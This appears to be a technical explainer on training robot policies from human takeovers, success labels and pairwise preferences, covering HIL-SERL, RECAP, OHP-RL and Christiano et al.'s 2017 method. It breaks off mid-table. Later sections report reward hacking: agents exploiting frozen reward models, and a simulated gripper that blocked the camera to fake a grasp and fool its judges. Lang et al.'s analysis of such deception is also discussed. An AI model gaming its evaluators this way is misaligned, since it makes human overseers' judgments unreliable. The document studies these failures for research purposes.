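| Imitation of 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% |
| Imitation of demonstrations and takeovers | 29% | 41% |
| Success reward and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% |
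| Success reward, demonstrations and takeovers | 100% | 100% |

The dashboard results are more surprising. Adding the reward to demonstrations made the robot worse than plain imitation, and adding takeovers to imitation helped by only six points, yet the robot trained with demonstrations, reward and takeovers never failed. This is probably because the robot rarely succeeded on its own, so the critic had few successes to learn from, while the person taking over kept bringing it back to positions where it was close to succeeding.

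Some tasks didn't need takeovers. The robot learned to flip an object in a pan from demonstrations and the reward alone, and its success rate was 100%, compared with 46% for imitation. Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower is too fast for a person to usefully take over, so the robot learned it from 30 demonstrations and the reward. Both movements are short, so each success label covers few decisions.

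### π*0.6: scoring actions by the time they save

HIL-SERL trains a small network for each task. π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) is a vision-language-action model with several billion weights. After it has learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, a method called RECAP trains it further in rounds. In each round, robots attempt a task many times, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the researchers then retrain the model on everything collected so far.

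RECAP turns the label into a reward that also counts time:

- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 for the last step if the attempt succeeded
- −C for the last step if it failed, where C is a large constant

The return from any moment of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps that were left. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict this number from the camera images and the instruction. It predicts a low value where attempts tend to end in failure. The advantage of an action then compares what the network expected with what it expects N steps later:

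A = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) + V(N steps later) − V(now)

During fine-tuning, N is 50 steps, about one second of movement. If the value function predicts 400 more steps as the arm reaches for a cup, and 330 more after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = +20, so the arm is 20 steps ahead of expectation. If the arm has instead taken a poor grip and the prediction has risen to 420, the advantage is −70. In a similar example from Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, a robot picks up the filter handle of an espresso machine at the wrong angle but fails only later, when it tries to lock the handle into the machine. A good value function predicts more remaining steps as soon as the robot makes the bad grasp, so the grasp receives a low advantage.

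RECAP then updates the policy. Many reinforcement-learning methods need the probability that the policy assigned to an action, which is hard to compute for a model that generates continuous movements the way this one does. RECAP avoids this problem with a method called advantage conditioning. During training, it adds a line of text to the model's input: "Advantage: positive" if the action's advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns to reproduce both kinds of action and to associate each with its line. When the robot is working, the input always contains the positive line.

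The resulting policy has a simple formula, in which π(a) is the probability of an action in all the data and π(a | positive) is its probability among the actions with a positive advantage:

new π(a) ∝ π(a) · [π(a | positive) / π(a)]^w

With w = 1, which Amin and colleagues use by default, this is π(a | positive). Suppose the arm gripped the cup by the handle in 30% of attempts and by the rim in 70%, and that 80% of the handle grips but only 20% of the rim grips got the positive line. The new policy uses the handle 63% of the time. With w = 2 it would do so 87% of the time, but high values of w can make the robot's movements too aggressive. Another round of practice moves the policy further toward the handle, because the new data contain more handle grips.

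The threshold sets how selective the training is. Usually, about 40% of the robot's own actions counted as positive, but the researchers lowered this to about 10% for folding T-shirts, where the robot was already reliable but slow. Actions from takeovers always counted as positive, whatever the value function predicted.

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on three kinds of task. The robot had to fold and stack a T-shirt or a pair of shorts within 200 seconds, or a button-up shirt within 500. It had to make a double espresso within 200 seconds without spilling, and fold, label and stack a cardboard box within 600. They compared RECAP with the same model after it had imitated demonstrations of the task. For button-up shirts and espresso, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was about 90% or more on every task except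 button-up shirts.

Some of these gains came without takeovers. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without takeovers raised successes per hour by 50%. In a stricter test, a folded shirt counted only if its collar faced up, and the shirt started in a position that usually made the earlier model fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without takeovers or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. For box assembly, each round combined 600 unassisted attempts with 360 that included takeovers. Successes per hour fell after the first round and reached twice the starting level after the second.

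Advantage conditioning also mattered. Given the same T-shirt data, two established ways of updating a policy, PPO and advantage-weighted regression, struggled to improve on the starting model. Advantage-weighted regression learns little from poor actions because it gives them little weight. RECAP keeps poor actions and marks them as poor, whereas the method of Chisari and colleagues left out everything that people had labelled bad.

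People still do a lot of work labeling the attempts, resetting the scene and supervising the takeovers. If every assisted box attempt ran to its ten-minute limit, one round would take 60 hours of supervised robot time.

### What followed in 2026

Other groups have adopted RECAP, mostly in modified form. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it for humanoid robots in shops using GR00T, a robot model with a different architecture, without needing to change that architecture. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, uses RECAP as a baseline with a separate value function for each task. Reproducing the original has been harder. No official code was available when *RePO-VLA* (2026) was submitted, so the paper later compared its method with a third-party version of RECAP. It tested only the advantage-conditioning part of RECAP on a fixed dataset and concluded that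 neither method had proved better.

*SimPT* (2026) points out that the value function can overfit because it learns from the same attempts that it then scores. It can memorise those attempts instead of learning what makes them go well. In the extreme case, it would predict each attempt's outcome correctly from the first image. A bad grasp would not change its prediction, and the formula above would give every action an advantage of exactly zero. *SimPT* uses simulation to develop a correction that includes smoothing the value estimates. On a real robot that plugged in Ethernet cables, the corrected version solved all 18 of the test scenarios that standard RECAP had solved and performed better overall.

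Since π*0.6, Physical Intelligence has published a method for precise tasks that learns online from a few hours of data (March 2026). It extracts a compact signal from the large model for a faster learner to use. The company introduced a new general model, π0.7, in April, and in October it opened a test version of a service that lets customers fine-tune its models for their own robots.

### What does a takeover mean?

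If the table-setting arm reaches for the rim of the cup and the person takes over to lift it by the handle, HG-DAgger and RECAP treat the person's movement as a correct action to copy. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also note that taking over is disruptive, that its quality varies even among experts, and that it doesn't teach subtler things such as speed. HIL-SERL assumes less about the correction. It records what the person did and uses the success reward to estimate how good it was.

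A takeover may be a penalty on what the robot did just before, as well as a demonstration of what to do, because the person would have left a good approach alone. It may express a preference, meaning that the person's action was better than the robot's but not necessarily the best possible. Or it may be evidence about a hidden reward, such as the person's unstated view that holding a cup by the rim is worse. As a demonstration, the takeover teaches the robot how to lift the cup from this position. As a penalty, it teaches the robot to stay away from the rim, and as evidence about the reward, it could change how the robot handles glasses and bowls.

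Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one model for all such signals. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when the person doesn't think of it as choosing. Each option c stands for some robot behaviour, and r(c) is the average reward of that behaviour by the person's hidden standard r. The person chooses better options more often, but not always:

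P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over all the options c′ in the set. The number β describes how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they nearly always choose the best option. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to update its belief about the standard:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

For a takeover, the person's options might be to let the robot continue or to steer it. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the person cares about a safe grip or only about speed. If they care about grip, the robot's course is worth 2 to them and their own is worth 5. If they care only about speed, the robot's course is worth 5 and their own is worth 4. With β = 1, they would take over with probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, so after a takeover the robot should raise its probability that they care about grip from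 50% to 78%. With β = 0.1, for a distracted or clumsy person, the same takeover raises it only to 55%.

Doing nothing is also a choice in this model. If the person had let the robot continue, the probability of the grip hypothesis would have fallen to 6% with β = 1. That update would be a serious mistake if the person had been looking at their phone instead of the robot.

The same model describes the other kinds of feedback if the set of options changes. For a preference, the options are the two attempts shown, and the formula becomes the one Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. For a demonstration, they are all the movements the person could have made, and for an off switch, they are stopping the robot or letting it run. The model's weakness is that a designer has to specify the options and β, and people don't state either. The person may have ignored the handle because they never thought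 of it, or taken over because they were impatient.

### OHP-RL: the person's action against the robot's

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats takeovers as preferences in a system much like HIL-SERL. At each step of a takeover, the system stores the person's action and the action that the policy proposed in the same situation. Training then moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the proposed one, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues with a binary reward.

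The strength of this pull depends on the situation. A small network, the gate, learns to output a number g(s) between 0 and 1. In situations from takeovers, its target is

g(s) = σ(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, policy's current action))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. As the policy's actions become as good as the person's or better, the gate falls and the person's influence shrinks. Everywhere else, training pushes the gate towards zero, so that the preference doesn't spread to situations in which nobody expressed one.

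Mo and colleagues trained a robot arm on three tasks and tested it without a person there to take over. SiLRI, one of the methods they compared, adds a second policy that imitates the human takeovers, and keeps the main policy close to this second one.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell from above | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
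| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

HIL-SERL did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, but the tasks were different and the people running it were promoting another method. OHP-RL, which treats takeovers as preferences, did much better than SiLRI with the ball but barely better with the sandbag. Its advantage with the sandbag appeared in a second test, where people only moved the robot to a safe area without bringing it closer to the goal. SiLRI fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL fell from 68% to 52%. The evasive movements were still better than the ones they replaced, so they were useful as preferences even though they were poor examples to copy.

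On the bell task, a constant gate of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 100% to 76%. The rate returned to 100% when the gate's target was 0.5 during takeovers and zero elsewhere, although the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. So restricting the preference to the right situations restored reliability, and comparing Q values mainly added speed.

This reading still has a problem because OHP-RL records a rejection at every step of the takeover, although the person rejected only the course the robot was on when they took over. At some later steps, the person has already rescued the cup and the robot's proposal may be good.

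### When people take over late

A person who is distracted, or who hopes the robot will recover, may not take over until several seconds after the first mistake. Such late takeovers teach the robot how to recover from mistakes but not how to avoid them. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, with a program acting as the expert. With the same amount of expert data, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 when takeovers came early, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with long delay.

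Spencer and colleagues had earlier proposed learning from the timing of takeovers by penalising the moments just before them. If the person reacts late, the penalised window has to be longer, so it includes good actions as well as bad ones. Zhu and colleagues instead assume that the person adds up the robot's errors over a recent window and takes over when the total passes a threshold α, which is lower for an alert person than for a distracted one. After a takeover, the person rates the delay from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that they could no longer prevent.

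These ratings show which stretches of behaviour can be compared. If a slow supervisor took over during stretch A and an alert one let stretch B pass, A was worse. The method, LfDI, doesn't compare the two if the alert supervisor took over during A and the slow one let B pass, because either could be worse. From the valid pairs it learns a cost for each action, using the formula of Christiano and colleagues. It also learns to give an expert's action a higher cost the further random noise moves it from the original. The policy then imitates the takeovers and avoids high-cost actions everywhere.

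People supervised simulated cars in three traffic settings. The table shows how often a test drive ended with the car crashed, off the road or on the wrong side of it.

| Setting | HG-DAgger | Spencer and colleagues' method | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Left turn at a junction | 45% | 44% | 40% |

The motorway gain came with the most data, more than 2,200 takeovers. The difference at the junction was about as large as the variation within each method. The ratings also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced people's own ratings on the motorway with rougher ones, the figure for LfDI rose from 34% to 58%. Without the noise term, nearly every drive ended early. None of this work has involved a physical robot.

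### The seconds before a takeover

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied what a correction and its timing each reveal. They used a real robot arm and 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised pick-and-place trials. They converted each correction into a set of preferences in two ways. The first treated the corrected movement as better than the robot's planned one at each of 30 matching points. The second treated every moment before the takeover as better than the next, as if the robot's behaviour had steadily deteriorated until the person acted. They also tried a version in which the behaviour improved to a peak before declining.

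A network learned to score behaviour from each set. Since nobody can observe the person's true standard, the researchers tested whether the scores could predict where the person wanted the object to go and how soon the person would take over. In preliminary runs, preferences from the correction were best at predicting the goal, with a mismatch of 0.07 (zero is perfect) against 0.16 for the steady-decline preferences. Steady decline was better at predicting the time of takeover, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18 for the correction. The version with a peak was worse than steady decline on both.

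Using both sets gave results close to the best on each question, including for people whose corrections were not in the network's training data. Comparing only neighbouring moments also worked better than comparing all earlier moments with all later ones, which suggests that a takeover reflects the most recent decline in the robot's performance more than the whole attempt. Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a robot on the scores, so it is not yet known whether doing so would make takeovers less frequent.

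### How much of the success is due to the binary reward?

In HIL-SERL, the reward and human takeovers achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. On the dashboard task, the success rate was 0% with only the reward, 41% with only takeovers, and 100% with both. Similarly, when Mo and colleagues removed the reward from the policy's training and kept only the preferences, success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%. The person gets the robot into situations where it can learn from success labels, and training on those labels then corrects what the person does badly or slowly.

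The T-shirt and collar results for RECAP are the best evidence that success labels help, because they involved no human takeovers. Two rounds of 600 labels, at most 1,200 bits in total, were enough to remove a persistent mistake. But the robot had already learned to fold shirts from demonstrations, so the labels were only needed to select among things it sometimes did already. RECAP also used the time each attempt took, which required no human effort to record. A success in 90 seconds gets the same label as one in 180, but the value function learns from the difference.

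The robot could not have learned from success labels and completion times why a collar should face up, or that a shirt pulled tight enough to stretch is badly folded. For the collar, researchers had to add its orientation to the definition of success and collect 1,200 new attempts. Box assembly is the hardest case to interpret. The main experiments include no version of it without human takeovers, so we don't know how much the takeovers contributed to the doubled output.

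## Christiano et al. 2017: a reward model learned from comparisons

HIL-SERL and RECAP rely on people who can define success and steer the robot well enough to help it. For many tasks, people can't do both. It is hard to define when a table looks inviting, and few people could steer a robot through a backflip, although most would recognise a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) looked for a way that people without technical training could teach such tasks without spending much time on it.

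The main obstacle was the time people would have to spend, because an algorithm such as COACH learns only while a person is giving feedback. Some of the agents in this project played video games for 50 million steps, or about 900 hours at normal speed, so scoring every step would take a person more than five months of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people less than 1% of the agents' behaviour and trained a reward model to predict their judgments of it. The reward model then scored the rest.

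Learning from comparisons was already an established idea. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used comparisons between pairs of short trajectories that started from the same situation. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) compared each new whole attempt with the best so far, and its learner needed only about two dozen answers to drive an underpowered car up a hill. In both projects, the tasks were small and a program stood in for the human expert. Christiano and colleagues worked with real people, neural networks and much harder tasks. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, but needed less than ten times as much human time because their clips were short.

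### Acting, comparing and fitting

The method trains two networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model takes an observation o and an action a, and outputs a predicted reward r̂(o, a). Three processes run in parallel:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the policy's recent behaviour, and a person says which clip in each pair is better.
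3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and its new predictions become the policy's reward.

The reward therefore keeps changing while the policy learns. Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement-learning algorithms that handle this well: TRPO for simulated robots and A2C for games.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the system discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Most of the people were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received instructions about what mattered in each task, such as moving to the right as fast as possible, and were told to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. An answer took three to five seconds on average.

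### From choices to numbers

The reward model never receives a number from a person, so training needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 to estimate scores from pairwise comparisons. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip 1, and R₂ the same sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

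P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

This is Jeon and colleagues' general formula for human choices, with the two clips as the options and β = 1. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the table-setting arm reaches for the cup's handle in clip 1 and hovers above the table in clip 2, and the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73. Sums of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Since the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, the system shifts and scales the rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread before using them to train the policy.

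People also press the wrong key sometimes, even when one clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up project, write this as

P′ = 0.9 · P + 0.05

In the example, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.71.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

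loss = −Σ [μ₁ · log P′(1 preferred) + μ₂ · log P′(2 preferred)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5, and the loss is lowest when the two clips have equal sums of predicted reward. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the person chooses clip 1, as predicted, and 1.23 if they choose clip 2. A surprising answer therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one.

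The 10% assumption limits how much one wrong label can add to the loss. If the sums differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong key, the loss is 10 under the plain formula but 3 under the adjusted one. Ibarz and colleagues later estimated that people in their experiments mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs.

The formula and loss are still in use. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the standard framework and builds on them to learn from several people who want different things.

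### How binary answers produce a dense reward

Like a success label, a comparison without ties carries at most one bit, but a reward model trained on many comparisons gives the policy a reward at every step. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents this as a way to get a dense reward without designing one from images.

Learning from comparisons works because the reward model scores single steps, even though people compare only whole clips. Suppose each clip contains two movements, and a person prefers "reach for the handle, hover" to "hover, hover", and "hover, hover" to "hover, knock the rim". A clip's score is the sum of its movements' rewards, and a movement has to get the same reward wherever it appears. Rewards of +1 for reaching, 0 for hovering and −1 for knocking the rim fit both choices. The model can then score an attempt that nobody has judged. If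 the arm reaches, reaches again, knocks the rim and hovers, it receives +1, +1, −1 and 0, whereas a success label would give this failed attempt a single 0 at the end.

Real images aren't labelled as one of three movements, so the network has to learn which visible features the preferred clips share. A single comparison still leaves a credit-assignment problem, because it raises the predicted reward of every step in the preferred clip equally. But a clip from the robot tasks contains only 15 to 60 steps, and the same movement soon appears in other comparisons alongside different movements, which helps the reward model learn which movements people prefer. The reward model learns this once, and the policy can then use the result for millions of steps.

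Comparisons are also informative before the robot has ever succeeded. Every attempt is labeled a failure at that stage, but one can still be better than another. If either of two attempts is equally likely to be the better one, a person's choice between them provides one bit of information.

Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing clips with rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing clips with rewards of 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the size of the gap only if it is also trained on comparisons with clips whose rewards fall in between.

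The way people compare clips may make the learned reward even more useful to the policy. When Christiano and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry formula, they assume that people compare the total reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people often don't. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall in one clip but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape reduces the second clip's reward, so the first has the higher total, but most people would probably prefer the second.

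Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which measures how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Suppose the arm has to carry the cup to a mark as quickly as possible, so the true reward is −1 for every step until it arrives. In one clip it moves two steps towards the mark, and in the other it moves two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a person who compared totals would choose at random. But the arm that moved away has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so its clip has a regret of 4, while the other has a regret of 0. A person who compared regret would choose the better clip 98% of the time.

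A reward model trained on such choices learns to give about 0 for a step towards the mark and −2 for a step away, even though the true reward is −1 for both. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that the model learns approximately the advantage of each action relative to the best policy. If the approximation were exact, the robot could simply take the action with the highest immediate reward. Potential-based shaping would produce the same reward if an engineer knew the best achievable return from every situation and used it as the potential. This may explain why the method works so well even though the formula describes people poorly.

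The evidence on how people choose comes from a grid world, where the regret formula predicted human preferences better than the sum of rewards did. Instructions can also influence how people choose, and telling contractors to judge only what they see probably pushes them towards comparing total rewards. The learned advantage is also only approximate. Knox and colleagues found that errors do the most harm when a sequence of actions returns to its starting point with a positive total reward, because a policy can then repeat the sequence forever.

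### Which clips to show

Some questions waste the person's time because the reward model already predicts the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a group of three reward models, called an ensemble, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. They averaged the models' rescaled outputs to get the reward. The models tend to disagree more where they have less data.

The system chose which pairs of clips to ask about by drawing ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed. Each reward model predicted which clip the person would prefer, and the system kept the pairs on which the predictions differed most. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the person will prefer clip 1. Whichever clip the person chooses, one model's prediction will be badly wrong, so the answer will help. If all three give 0.5, the average is the same, but every model rates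 the clips as about equally good, and the answer is likely to help less.

The benefit of choosing questions this way varies a lot. In Wilson and colleagues' version of the hill-climbing car, 50 chosen questions were as useful as more than 500 random ones, which often showed nearly indistinguishable pairs. Choosing questions hardly helped in two of their other three tasks, including balancing a bicycle. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, and they called disagreement a crude measure of an answer's value. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the method because it was no better than random choice and slowed training. Adikari and colleagues also choose pairs at random and report that a selective method brought only a modest gain.

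### What the agents learned in simulation

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its progress. They also blacked out the score in the games and removed signals that would have revealed the goal, such as an attempt ending when the robot fell over. For comparison, they ran the method with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

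| Task | Human comparisons | Who compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Contractors, and one of the researchers for two tasks | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Clear progress on most games, failure on Qbert |
| Backflips with a one-legged robot | 900 | The researchers | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
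| Running on one leg with a two-legged robot | 800 | The researchers | Moved forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | The researchers | Stayed almost level for much of the game |

On two tasks, human comparisons worked better than a reward written by a programmer. In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to the right. Contractors were told to judge clips first by whether the robot was standing upright, and this guided the robot better than the bonus for staying upright in the original reward. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent scores by overtaking other cars but rarely does so through random exploration. Contractors preferred clips in which the car was getting closer to overtaking, so the agent was rewarded for progress that the game doesn't score.

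Each human result comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three or five, so the size of these advantages is uncertain. On Enduro, an agent trained with A2C on the program's comparisons scored about zero, but Ibarz and colleagues reached about 1,600 with the same kind of comparisons using the DQN algorithm. The contractors therefore seem to have made up for A2C's weak exploration.

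In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour. The agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because clips of under two seconds are confusing in this game. Ibarz and colleagues later found that their Qbert reward model, when trained on human feedback, missed small differences such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it tracked the score well over longer stretches of play.

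Human attempts to encourage progress can also backfire. In Pong and Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues' contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes benefit from missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive.

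The backflip is the best-known result because the task came with no reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching it took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which mainly rewarded rotating backwards and gave a bonus for height. The simulated robot trained on that reward also learned to flip, but less elegantly. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show how easily a newcomer could teach a backflip.

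### The price of an answer

Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing time for one Atari game cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons much further would gain little, because computing would soon become the larger expense. That argument depends on fast simulation, since seventy hours of experience would take a single real robot nearly three days of nonstop practice. HIL-SERL, by comparison, learned most of its tasks in at most two and a half hours. Later researchers had to make far better use of each attempt before physical robots could learn this way.

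Comparisons also convey information slowly, at a few hundred bits per hour by Ibarz and colleagues' estimate. They found that starting from a few human demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random play almost never scores, comparisons alone produced no progress. People can't express a preference for a useful behaviour that never appears in the agent's clips.

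Some of the people involved wanted richer feedback from the start. *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (The Register, 2017) quotes a suggestion that people could communicate more in less time by using language or pointing to the part of the screen that shows good behaviour. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) also names natural-language feedback as a possible next step.

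### Clips against frames, and choices against scores

Christiano and colleagues tested parts of their design by removing them one at a time, with the program making the comparisons. When they replaced clips with single frames on the robotics tasks, the agents did much worse with the same number of comparisons. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even the shortest clips, and after that the time they took grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips that were long enough to justify this initial effort. Adikari and colleagues likewise found that clip length mattered more than which pairs people saw.

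The researchers also had the program score each clip with its true total reward instead of comparing clips, and trained the reward model to predict that score. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though a score contains more information. This was probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made the exact numbers hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers had limited the rewards to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better. The test probably made scoring look better than it would with people, because the program's scores were always consistent. The researchers had originally chosen comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

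### Why feedback has to continue during learning

In another test, the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the beginning of training. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and each scores when the other misses. Some agents trained with this reward model learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

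An untrained player misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few long rallies or winning shots. A reward model can learn from such clips that missing the ball is bad, but not much about what a skilled player should do next. As the policy improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model had to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model can then predict too high a reward, which draws the policy towards the situations where its prediction is wrong. A rally with a positive predicted reward is also the kind of loop that Knox and colleagues warn about, because the agent can collect the reward repeatedly.

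More comparisons at the start might not have solved the problem. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models that had already trained successful agents, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents never did significantly better than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though the frozen models had learned from up to 6,800 comparisons made throughout the original training. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed. They had exploited errors in the reward model that the original agents never encountered, so no comparison had corrected those errors.

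Continued feedback tends to correct the mistakes in a reward model that a policy exploits. The more the policy exploits a mistake, the more often the resulting behaviour appears in the clips. People judge those clips to be worse, and the updated reward model stops rewarding the behaviour. Singh and colleagues' robot benefited from the same effect when it asked its user about the images its classifier rated most highly. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only when they stopped the feedback, although agents that kept receiving comparisons sometimes got worse for a while before recovering.

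This correction doesn't need a constant rate of feedback. On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons before training began, then gradually lowered the rate, which had halved after two million steps. But someone still has to be available to make comparisons throughout training, and old comparisons can't replace new ones.

### The gripper that only appeared to grasp

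Continued feedback works only if people can recognise the bad behaviour. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object. The people comparing the clips preferred this behaviour because it looked like a successful grasp.

The false grasp is an example of reward hacking of a human judge. The reward model correctly predicted what people would choose, but the people were mistaken, so more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the behavior. In Pong, more comparisons would have helped because the reward model was wrong about what people wanted.

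Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse such cases mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a person sees only part of the situation, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the clip with the higher expected reward under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, the standard method then finds the policy that looks best to the person, which may not be the best policy.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a false one 0. When the gripper blocks the view, the judge thinks there is an 80% chance that it is holding the object, and so values the false grasp at 0.8. A robot that tries to grasp the object in full view succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge correctly values its attempts at 0.6 on average. Training therefore favours the false grasp.

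Lang and colleagues prove that when this kind of training settles on a policy that is worse than the best one, the policy has at least one of two faults. It may make people overestimate its results more than the best policy would, as the false grasp does. Or it may give up some real performance to look better, as a table-setting arm would if it held every cup up to the camera before putting it down. The proof assumes that the same situation always looks the same to the judge.

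Lang and colleagues show that if the designers know what the judge can see and what the judge believes about the rest, the learning algorithm can take this into account and sometimes infer what the judge really wants. In other cases, several rewards fit all the answers equally well, and more comparisons from the same viewpoint cannot tell them apart. OpenAI solved its problem more simply, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge how far the gripper was from the object.

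## Preference learning on physical robots after 2017

Christiano and colleagues' method relied on fast simulation and on new human comparisons throughout training. A physical robot arm practises in real time, so a person would have to be available for days to make the comparisons, and someone would have to reset the objects after each failure.

The 2017 method also discarded each attempt soon after using it. Its learning algorithms are on-policy, meaning that every update needs new attempts by the current policy. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argue in *PEBBLE* that this wastes human effort as well as practice. Researchers have since tried to learn more from each comparison and attempt, though mostly in simulation.

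### Choosing the comparison that teaches most

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe each trajectory by a few hand-chosen features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the system only has to learn the weights w. It keeps a probability for each possible set of weights and updates it after every answer. The next question is the pair of trajectories that maximises

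min over answers q of E[1 − P(q | w)]

Here P(q | w) is the probability that a person with weights w gives answer q, and E averages over the system's current beliefs about w. The term in brackets is the fraction of a hypothesis's probability that the answer would remove. Taking the minimum ensures that the question is useful whichever trajectory the person chooses.

Searching for the best pair takes computing time while the person waits. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) therefore selected questions in batches, choosing pairs that differed from one another so that the answers would not repeat the same information. Bıyık and colleagues (2019) then replaced the objective with information gain, which uses Shannon's entropy H:

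information gain = H(E[P(q | w)]) − E[H(P(q | w))]

The first term measures how uncertain the system is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain the answer would remain if the person's weights were known. A good question has an answer that the system can't predict but the person can give easily.

Suppose the system gives equal probability to two hypotheses: the owner of the table-setting arm cares mainly about gentleness, or mainly about speed. The table compares three possible questions.

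| Pair of attempts | Chance of choosing the first attempt if gentleness matters | Chance if speed matters | 2017 objective | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
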